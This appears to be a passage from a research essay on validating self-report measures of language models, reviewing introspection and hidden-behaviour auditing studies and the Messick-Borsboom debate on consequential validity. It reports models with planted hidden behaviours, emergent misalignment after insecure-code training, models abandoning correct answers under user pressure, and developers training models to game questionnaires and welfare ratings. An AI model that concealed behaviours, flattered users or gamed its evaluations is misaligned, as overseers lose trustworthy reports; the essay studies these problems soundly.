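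With language models, a researcher can create the comparison groups herself. She trains some copies of a model to take risks and others to avoid them, then gives them all to a colleague who doesn't know which is which. If his test separates the two groups, it has detected an effect of the training, because the copies were identical beforehand. However, the training may have changed more than risk-taking.

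A version that needs no training sets the attribute by prompt. *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* (2026) uses prompts describing 50 personas with known Big Five profiles and compares those profiles with the ones estimated from the answers. But the persona's description is in the prompt while the model answers, so the model can take its answers directly from the description.

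Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, fine-tuned GPT-4o to have random preferences, which it couldn't guess from common sense, and found that it could report them. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, used the same design to follow how this ability develops. They took 100 characters, each paired with a type of product, and gave each character five random weights p_i between −100 and 100. The character's liking for a product is

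U = Σ p_i·z_i

where z_i is the product's value on feature i, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Suppose Gregor Samsa has a weight of 100 for the noise of a washing machine and −40 for its price, and ignore the other features. A quiet, expensive machine with values of 0.2 and 0.9 gets 20 − 36 = −16. A loud, cheap one with values of 0.7 and 0.1 gets 70 − 4 = 66, so the model learns to choose the loud one for him.

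Atkinson and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on such choices alone. In separate conversations, they asked it to state the weights and compared its answers with the weights that best explained its choices. Early in training, at checkpoint 1,000, the model already chose well, with the weights behind its choices correlating at 0.82 with the planted weights. But its stated weights correlated at only about 0.25 with the weights behind its choices. By checkpoint 3,000, these correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83.

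So two versions of one model made similar choices but differed greatly in how accurately they described themselves. If this also holds for risk-taking, a questionnaire could be valid for a model late in its training but invalid for the same model earlier. Models from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters all learned to choose well, but only the largest began to report its new preferences accurately.

The difference may depend on where in the network the model stores the preferences. The later version of the 32-billion-parameter model stored them five or six layers earlier, perhaps early enough for the layers that put things into words to use them. A 14-billion-parameter model reported its preferences poorly when Atkinson and colleagues trained all 40 of its layers, but markedly better when they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20.

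They also looked for a shared cause, which Morris and Plunkett had asked for. In 32 pairs of models, they found the parts of the adapter that mattered most for one task (choosing or reporting), switched on only those, and gave the model the other task. Models with accurate self-reports needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the others to recover the same share of the adapter's effect. Choosing and reporting therefore seem to depend on many of the same trained parts in these models, which makes a complete bypass less likely. A related measure of overlap between the two tasks differed clearly between the two groups on average, but not for every model, so it can't be used to certify an individual model.

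The preferences in this experiment belong to Gregor Samsa and other characters, so the results are better evidence about personas' attributes than about the model's dispositions. A model may have learned that Samsa likes loud washing machines without being disposed to buy one itself.

### How a planted attribute differs from a natural one

The lottery questions named the attribute and offered a choice of answers. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) asked open questions, such as whether the model had any unusual characteristics. They planted behaviours in hundreds of models, from mentioning tidal pools in any context to playing down fire risks. Without further help, Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters described their planted behaviour less than 10% of the time. Shenoy and colleagues then trained one extra adapter to make models with known behaviours report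 them. When they added it to models it hadn't been trained on, the largest of these models described their behaviours 77.3% of the time. This resembles calibrating a test on known groups before using it on new people.

How researchers plant a behaviour also affects how easily it can be found. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent investigate 56 models with hidden behaviours. The agent identified the behaviour more often in models trained on synthetic documents than in models trained on demonstrations of the behaviour.

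A natural attribute may be even harder to detect. Shenoy and colleagues compared behaviours planted after training the extra adapter with the same behaviours already present in the model underneath it. Models reported the new behaviours in 22 and 26% of answers, but the old ones in only 8 and 10%. The old behaviours were also planted, so this doesn't quite test natural attributes, but it suggests that models can report a recent change more easily than something they have done all along.

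The results are worse for behaviour that nobody deliberately trained into the model. Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, asked models to predict their own behaviour in nine evaluations. One measured how often a model gives up a correct answer when the user objects, in each school or university subject. Llama 3.3 70B predicted 0% for every subject, so its predictions did not help identify where it would give in. Across all evaluations and models, predictions from a general description of the situation had a correlation of only 0.04 with behaviour. Showing models the exact test questions raised this to 0.24, but asking them about "capable AI agents in general" did about as well (0.28).

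These correlations compare one model's behaviour across situations, so they don't show how well a questionnaire would rank several models. They do show that a model can report a tendency that researchers have just trained into it but still report its other tendencies poorly. Blandfort and Pawar also fine-tuned models on records of their own behaviour. The models got better at predicting that behaviour, but the training also changed it, so their predictions partly described how they had behaved before the training.

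### Narrow training with broad effects

Fine-tuning can also be a fat-handed intervention. The best-known example is emergent misalignment. In the *Nature* paper *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley and others trained models to write code with security flaws, and the models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code.

If such a model also gave higher ratings on the risk questionnaire, we couldn't conclude that writing unsafe code had made it a risk-taker, since it might be playing a villain who says reckless things. The training may have changed one broad property, and the unsafe code may be only one sign of it. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) cites work by Soligo and others that fits this idea. Models that had become misaligned through different training had similar internal representations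 of misalignment, and a direction taken from one model removed the misalignment in others.

Training on risky choices could likewise create a generally reckless or disreputable character, but Bozoukov and colleagues found some evidence against this. They trained copies of a Qwen coding model on either risky choices or insecure code, and made vectors from each. Each kind of vector produced self-descriptions matching its own subject in more than 75% of answers. The risky-choice vectors made the model describe its code as insecure in only 18 to 22% of answers, and the insecure-code vectors made it call itself risk-seeking in 10 or 11%. This is a useful test of specificity, but it covers only what the models said about themselves. Other side effects can be hard to foresee. For example, Banayeeanzade and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to be more neurotic made it easier to persuade to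 break its safety rules.

### Why vectors made from choices behaved differently

Kocielnik and colleagues' own-choice vectors changed gambling a great deal but hardly changed self-report, even at higher doses. Wang and colleagues, however, changed what a model said about itself with a single vector trained on choices.

How the vectors were made could explain this. Subtracting averages captures whatever differs between two sets of games, including how favourable the games are. Training adjusts a vector until it produces the risky choice in every scenario, and a vector for a general leaning towards risk would do that well.

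The choices differed too. Kocielnik and colleagues took each vector from one game, while the models in the fine-tuning studies were trained on many scenarios, each with a risky and a safe option. In testing, the fine-tuned models mostly answered direct questions about risk, some of them about lotteries, whereas the steered models rated activities such as sky-diving or filled in a Big Five test. Perhaps a model trained on lotteries would rate sky-diving just as it did before. Finally, the fine-tuning studies used Gemma models with 9 and 12 billion parameters, and Kocielnik and colleagues used other models with 7 or 8 billion.

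The first two explanations seem the most plausible, because own-choice vectors kept only 7% of their effect in a second gambling task. To decide between the explanations, a researcher could make four vectors in the same model, two from lotteries and two from card games. In each pair, she would make one vector by subtracting averages and the other by training. She would then test all four on the direct questions, the risk questionnaire and new gambling tasks, and repeat the experiment in Gemma and Llama.

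| If the difference comes from | we should see that |
|---|---|
| how the researchers made the vector | both trained vectors change self-report |
| which choices they used | both lottery vectors change self-report |
| which questions they asked | answers to the direct questions change, but questionnaire ratings don't |
| which models they tested | the same vectors work in Gemma but not in Llama |

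If only the vector trained on lotteries works, then both the method and the choices matter.

A steering vector could raise a model's questionnaire ratings without acting through its risk-taking. To check, a researcher would first find the parts of the model through which the vector changes its gambling. While the steered model fills in the questionnaire, she would reset only those parts to the values they have without the vector. The ratings depended on those parts if they fall back, but if they stay high, the vector raised them through other parts of the model.

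## Whether consequences belong to validity when a model is tested

Suppose a bank's researchers run this experiment on Model B and find that its ratings depend on the parts that change its gambling. They now have good evidence that the questionnaire measures risk-taking in Model B, but they still don't know whether clients will do better if the bank chooses models by their scores on it. Borsboom holds that this question isn't about validity. Messick thought that part of it is, though a smaller part than people often suppose.

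### What Messick claimed

Messick argued in his 1995 article that bad consequences count against a test's validity only if they come from a defect in the test, such as construct underrepresentation or construct-irrelevant variance. He explicitly denied that bad consequences alone make a test invalid, though his view is often summarized that way.

Suppose the bank chooses Model A for its low score of 2.4, and Model A then loses a client's savings. If the whole market crashed and a careful trader would have lost just as much, we learn nothing about the questionnaire from the loss. If Model A borrows heavily to invest and none of the items asks about borrowing, the loss comes from construct underrepresentation. If Model A scored low only because it tends to pick low numbers, the loss comes from construct-irrelevant variance. The client loses the same amount in all three cases, but only the last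 two count against using the questionnaire to choose traders.

Good consequences can't make up for a defect either. Messick discusses testers who adjust the scores of minority groups to bring about an outcome they want. He calls these adjustments controversial and says they distort the meaning of the score. He holds that irrelevant variance is always a source of invalidity, even when someone introduces it on purpose.

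He also asked testers to consider consequences that haven't happened yet. He knew that forecasting them is hard, but a tester who has thought about likely side effects knows where to look for them and may be able to prevent them. He treated the consequences of misuse separately. If the bank used the risk questionnaire to choose a model to write its birthday cards, bad cards wouldn't be evidence of what the scores mean.

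Within these limits, consequences are evidence about what a test score means. Messick counted them among the relations in a construct's nomological network. If models with low risk-taking scores kept losing more of their clients' money than models with high scores, we would have to reconsider what the questionnaire measures.

### The case for leaving consequences out

A thermometer is still a good thermometer when a landlord uses its readings to argue that a freezing flat is just warm enough to let, because the flat's temperature determines the reading.

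Borsboom and colleagues take a similar view of psychological tests. As Hathcoat explains, they think a test can be valid and still have undesirable consequences. They also don't treat the usefulness of the SAT, an American test, for college admissions as a question of validity. They don't consider such questions unimportant, but they think a validator should ask whether the attribute causes the scores in the same way across populations and conditions.

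Cizek separates the question of what test scores mean from the question of whether anyone should use them for a particular purpose. One of his examples is a biology exam that pupils must pass to finish high school. If the requirement led more pupils to stay in school, that might be a reason to keep it, but it wouldn't show that the exam covers the biology curriculum. Even an exam that covers the curriculum perfectly might be a bad way to decide who gets a diploma. Cizek thinks the evidence on the two questions can't be combined into a single verdict, because strong evidence on one can't compensate for weak evidence on the other.

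He borrows a medical example from Mehrens. A man gets a high reading on a PSA test, a blood test for prostate cancer. Whether the reading correctly indicates cancer is a separate question from what the treatment then does to him.

Cizek allows for exceptions, and he illustrates them with his version of the assembly line example. Men and women packed golf balls into cartons, and the line was so close to them that the men, who had longer arms on average, were too cramped to work fast. The men's higher failure rate showed that something irrelevant was affecting the scores. But this is the kind of consequence that Messick wanted to count.

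Cizek says such cases are rare, and that people who talk about "consequential validity" usually mean effects on policy or society that don't affect what the scores mean. Messick also treated the bad effects of accurate scores as problems of social policy, so the two agree about most individual cases. They disagree about whether the *use* of a test can be valid or invalid. Cizek prefers to call it "justified" or "unjustified".

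### Shepard's defence of the broader definition

In 2016 Shepard replied to both Borsboom and Cizek, arguing that a tester can't work out what scores mean without knowing how they will be used. For example, a "reading test" with only phonics and vocabulary questions would not be valid for deciding whether phonics-only teaching works, because it leaves out comprehension. Similarly, a bank that bars models scoring above 4 needs precise scores around 4, while a researcher comparing many models needs precision across the whole scale.

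This shows that validators need to know a test's intended use, but not that the consequences of that use belong to validity. Cizek could design and check a test with its use in mind and still evaluate the consequences separately.

Shepard's other main argument is about honesty. Testing experts taught courts, politicians and the public to use the word "validity", and she thinks most of these people take it to mean that a test is adequate for its purpose. She says it would be a "bait-and-switch" to tell them a test is valid when one means only that the attribute causes some of the variation in scores. Her evidence about what people think is thin (it includes the number of visits to a Wikipedia page), and she calls the claim only "a fair bet". It still seems likely to be true, since few bank managers who read "a valid measure of risk-taking" would guess that risk-taking might explain only 0.4%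 of the differences between models, as it did in the invented example with the steering vectors.

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court ruled against a company that used intelligence tests to select employees for higher-level jobs. The tests had a discriminatory effect on Black employees, and the company had no evidence that the tests were related to job performance. Shepard reads the ruling as requiring more than evidence that the tests measured intelligence.

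She leaves some facts about a test's use out of validity, such as its price and whether a school can afford the computers. But she does count it as a validity problem if pupils do badly because they are unfamiliar with the software, since the scores then understate how well they read and write.

Another argument for including consequences in validity is strategic. In her 1993 review, Shepard mentions that Moss first defined validity without consequences and later included them, partly because she worried that people would otherwise think them less important. The results of this strategy so far are mixed. Cizek points out that nobody has ever produced the integrated judgement of meaning and use that Messick called for, and Bean and colleagues cited Messick but still left consequences out of their benchmark checklist.

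Shepard answers that Cizek looks for the evidence in a single publication, when it usually comes from a series of studies. One of her examples is a 1982 panel, which Messick helped to lead, on why so many minority children and boys were placed in special classes for pupils with low IQ scores. The panel drew on research about the poor teaching in these classes and the harm done by the labels. It concluded that an assessment should lead to teaching that helps the child. By this standard, even a better test would not be valid for placing children in classes that didn't help them.

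### When a test becomes training material

Publishing a test can change the models that take it, whereas reading a thermometer doesn't change the temperature. The test's questions may end up in training data unintentionally, or developers may deliberately train their models to score well.

Language testers call the effect of a test on teaching and learning "washback", a term Messick also used. Washback can be good if a test leads people to learn something useful. Shepard cites research on high-stakes school tests in which washback was mostly bad. Schools moved teaching time to the tested subjects and had pupils practise on questions that imitated the test format, which inflated the scores.

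For Messick, familiar test material is a source of construct-irrelevant easiness. He gives the example of a sight-reading exam in which some musicians already know the piece. They may play it beautifully, but the examiner doesn't find out how well they read music. The same is true of a model that has practised a benchmark's items.

A causal realist can describe this without mentioning values. Suppose a model's score depends on its risk-taking A as S = 2 + 0.6A, and the developer then trains it to answer 1 to every item. Let t be the share of the answer that this training determines, from 0 to 1:

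S = (1 − t)(2 + 0.6A) + t

Without the training (t = 0), raising A by 1 raises the score by 0.6, and at t = 0.5 it raises the score by 0.3. At t = 1 the model answers 1 however reckless it is, so the causal link is broken. By Borsboom's definition, the questionnaire is then no longer a valid measure of risk-taking in models trained this way.

When a model is partly trained (t = 0.5), risk-taking still affects its score, so the questionnaire is still valid. But a partly trained model with A = 3 scores 2.4, while an untrained model with A = 2 scores 3.2, so the more reckless model looks safer.

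Shepard raises a similar case against Borsboom and colleagues. She suggests that we would dispute the validity of an intelligence test if its scores also depended on opportunities to practise similar questions. She concludes that their definition works only when the attribute accounts for all the variation in scores. That goes too far, because Borsboom accepts that several things can cause the same score. By his definition the test is clearly valid, but knowing this doesn't help anyone who has to choose between the two models. A causal realist would have to add that the test is now badly biased.

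Once a test has been compromised, proponents of either view would stop comparing these models by their scores and write new items that the developers haven't seen. Cizek would agree without relying on his question about use, because he counts test security as part of the evidence for what scores mean.

They would also want to know whether the training changed risk-taking itself. A model that learns to give cautious answers might become more cautious, and then its lower score would be correct. In 1993 Shepard suggested studying a similar problem, coaching for the SAT, by comparing coached pupils with a randomly equivalent group and checking whether the coached scores predict college performance better or worse. With language models, a researcher could train half of a set of identical copies on the questionnaire and then let all of them trade. If the trained copies take the same risks as the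 others, the training has changed only their answers.

The views can lead to different decisions before the test is public. A follower of Messick has to consider what developers will do once banks choose models by this score, which is a reason to keep some items secret. A causal realist may well foresee the same problem and take the same precaution, but Borsboom's definition doesn't require it, since the questionnaire is valid as long as risk-taking affects the scores.

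### Self-ratings in a welfare assessment

Anthropic has published assessments of the possible welfare of some of its Claude models. Suppose that in such an assessment, a developer asks a model to rate how content it is with its situation from 0 to 9, and the model answers 7. The developer might infer only that the model tends to answer 7. The developer might also infer that the model is content, or that there is no need to change how people use it.

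The developer can support the first inference by repeating the question with different wordings and in different contexts. The second needs evidence about causes, but Martorell and Bianchi found almost no relation between a model's ratings and its state just before the question, as measured by their probes. The models they tested were fairly small. A frontier model's ratings might be more informative, but somebody would have to show this, and also show that the state behind the ratings is wellbeing and not, for example, a tendency to write cheerfully.

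The third inference is a decision about use. If the model is badly off, the developer may do nothing because of the 7. Under Messick's rule, this harm counts against using the rating if the model answered 7 only because it learned in training to sound content.

However, such a harm seems hard to discover. With the golf balls, the testers could see that the men were failing, and a bank can see how much money its models lose. Harm to a model's welfare might show up only in measures of its welfare, and the validity of those measures is in doubt. We therefore can't learn much from the consequences about what the rating means, and even a follower of Messick has to start with the causal question.

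Neither view justifies concluding that the model is content. Cizek would go further, since he calls it "professionally reckless" to use scores for anything when their meaning is unclear. A follower of Messick might decide that taking an unnecessary precaution is a minor mistake, while neglecting a model that is badly off could be a serious one. But that reasoning supports the precaution whether the model answers 7 or 2, so the rating does not affect the decision. The two views therefore differ mostly in wording here, at least while the evidence about the ratings is so weak.

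Publishing the ratings could also cause washback. If a rating of 3 brings bad publicity, developers have a reason to train their models to answer 7, which would make the ratings even less informative. As with the risk questionnaire, a follower of Messick would have to consider this before publishing any ratings.

### What a name suggests

A published score also needs a name, such as "wellbeing" or "personality". Shepard warns that construct labels can "smuggle in whole theories" without a test's users noticing. "Wellbeing" suggests that things can go well or badly for the model, and "personality" suggests that it will behave similarly next week and with other users. Members of the public who take such a name at face value make what Sühr and colleagues call an ontological error, which can affect whom they trust and blame.

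A client who reads that an AI adviser has a "cautious personality" may check its trades less often. If the personality score reflects only how the model fills in questionnaires, the client has given up a safeguard without good reason. A model described as having a "reckless personality" might lose customers even though it trades carefully.

If the adviser loses the client's savings, the name may also matter for liability. The bank could say that it relied on a valid personality test, and the client could ask what the test had to do with trading. *Griggs* was about discrimination in employment, and a court might treat a bank's choice of software differently. But the bank, like the company in *Griggs*, would lack evidence that the test was related to the job. Talk of a reckless personality could also shift the blame to the model, although the developer trained it and the bank let it trade.

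If nothing like wellbeing affects the ratings, both views reject the name "wellbeing". A causal realist says the test doesn't measure wellbeing, and a follower of Messick says the evidence doesn't support interpreting the ratings as a measure of it.

A name is harder to judge when it is arguably correct. Researchers might find an internal state that causes the ratings and does much of what wellbeing does in people, while nobody knows whether it involves any feeling. A causal realist could call this state "wellbeing", because what newspaper readers infer from the word doesn't affect whether it refers to the state. Messick asked whether the value implications of a name fit its theoretical implications, so a follower of his would have a reason to choose a more neutral name, or to state prominently that a low score doesn't show that the model suffers.

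A causal realist might add the same warning, but would see it as a matter of clear communication. A validation report without the warning could still be complete on Borsboom's view, but not on Messick's. The two views can therefore lead to different decisions about what researchers have to examine and publish about names.

### Whose consequences count

Messick was concerned about harm to "individuals or groups", by which he mostly meant the people who take the test. For instance, a history exam with difficult wording gives weak readers a lower score than their knowledge deserves. When a language model takes the test, the consequences mostly fall on others. Model B's developer may lose a contract if the model scores 4.1 only because it favours high numbers, and the bank's clients may lose money if Model A's score of 2.4 only reflects a preference for low ones. A lower cut-off protects the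 clients better but excludes more models that would have traded safely.

Shepard doesn't think validation can settle pure questions of value, such as whether all high school pupils should get an academic curriculum. How to weigh the clients' safety against a fair chance for developers seems to be such a question. But Shepard suggests looking to the groups affected by a test for rival explanations of its scores, and researchers can check some of these groups' claims. Developers may say that the questionnaire penalises a habit of choosing high numbers, and clients may say that low-scoring models lose just as much.

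She also compares the current requirements for tests to those for a new drug, whose makers must study its side effects as well as its intended effects before releasing it. By this standard, effects on the public count too, even though the public neither takes the test nor buys the model. For example, if many banks choose their models with the same questionnaire, their models may all sell in the same panic.

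Cizek would consider much the same groups. He wants testers to borrow methods from programme evaluation, first stating how they intend to use the scores and then identifying everyone with a stake in the outcome. Otherwise, he fears, the loudest and best-funded groups will decide how people use tests. So whose interests matter doesn't depend on whether consequences are part of validity.

It is less clear whether the models themselves count among those a test could harm. Messick's principles also apply to a school's dropout rate, though a school has no feelings, so applying them to a model doesn't imply that it has any. Messick, Shepard and Cizek were writing about tests of people, and they don't discuss whether a test could harm anything else that takes it. If models have interests, Messick's rule could cover harm to a model from a defective test just as it covers harm to a pupil, but the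 rule can't be used to decide whether they have any.
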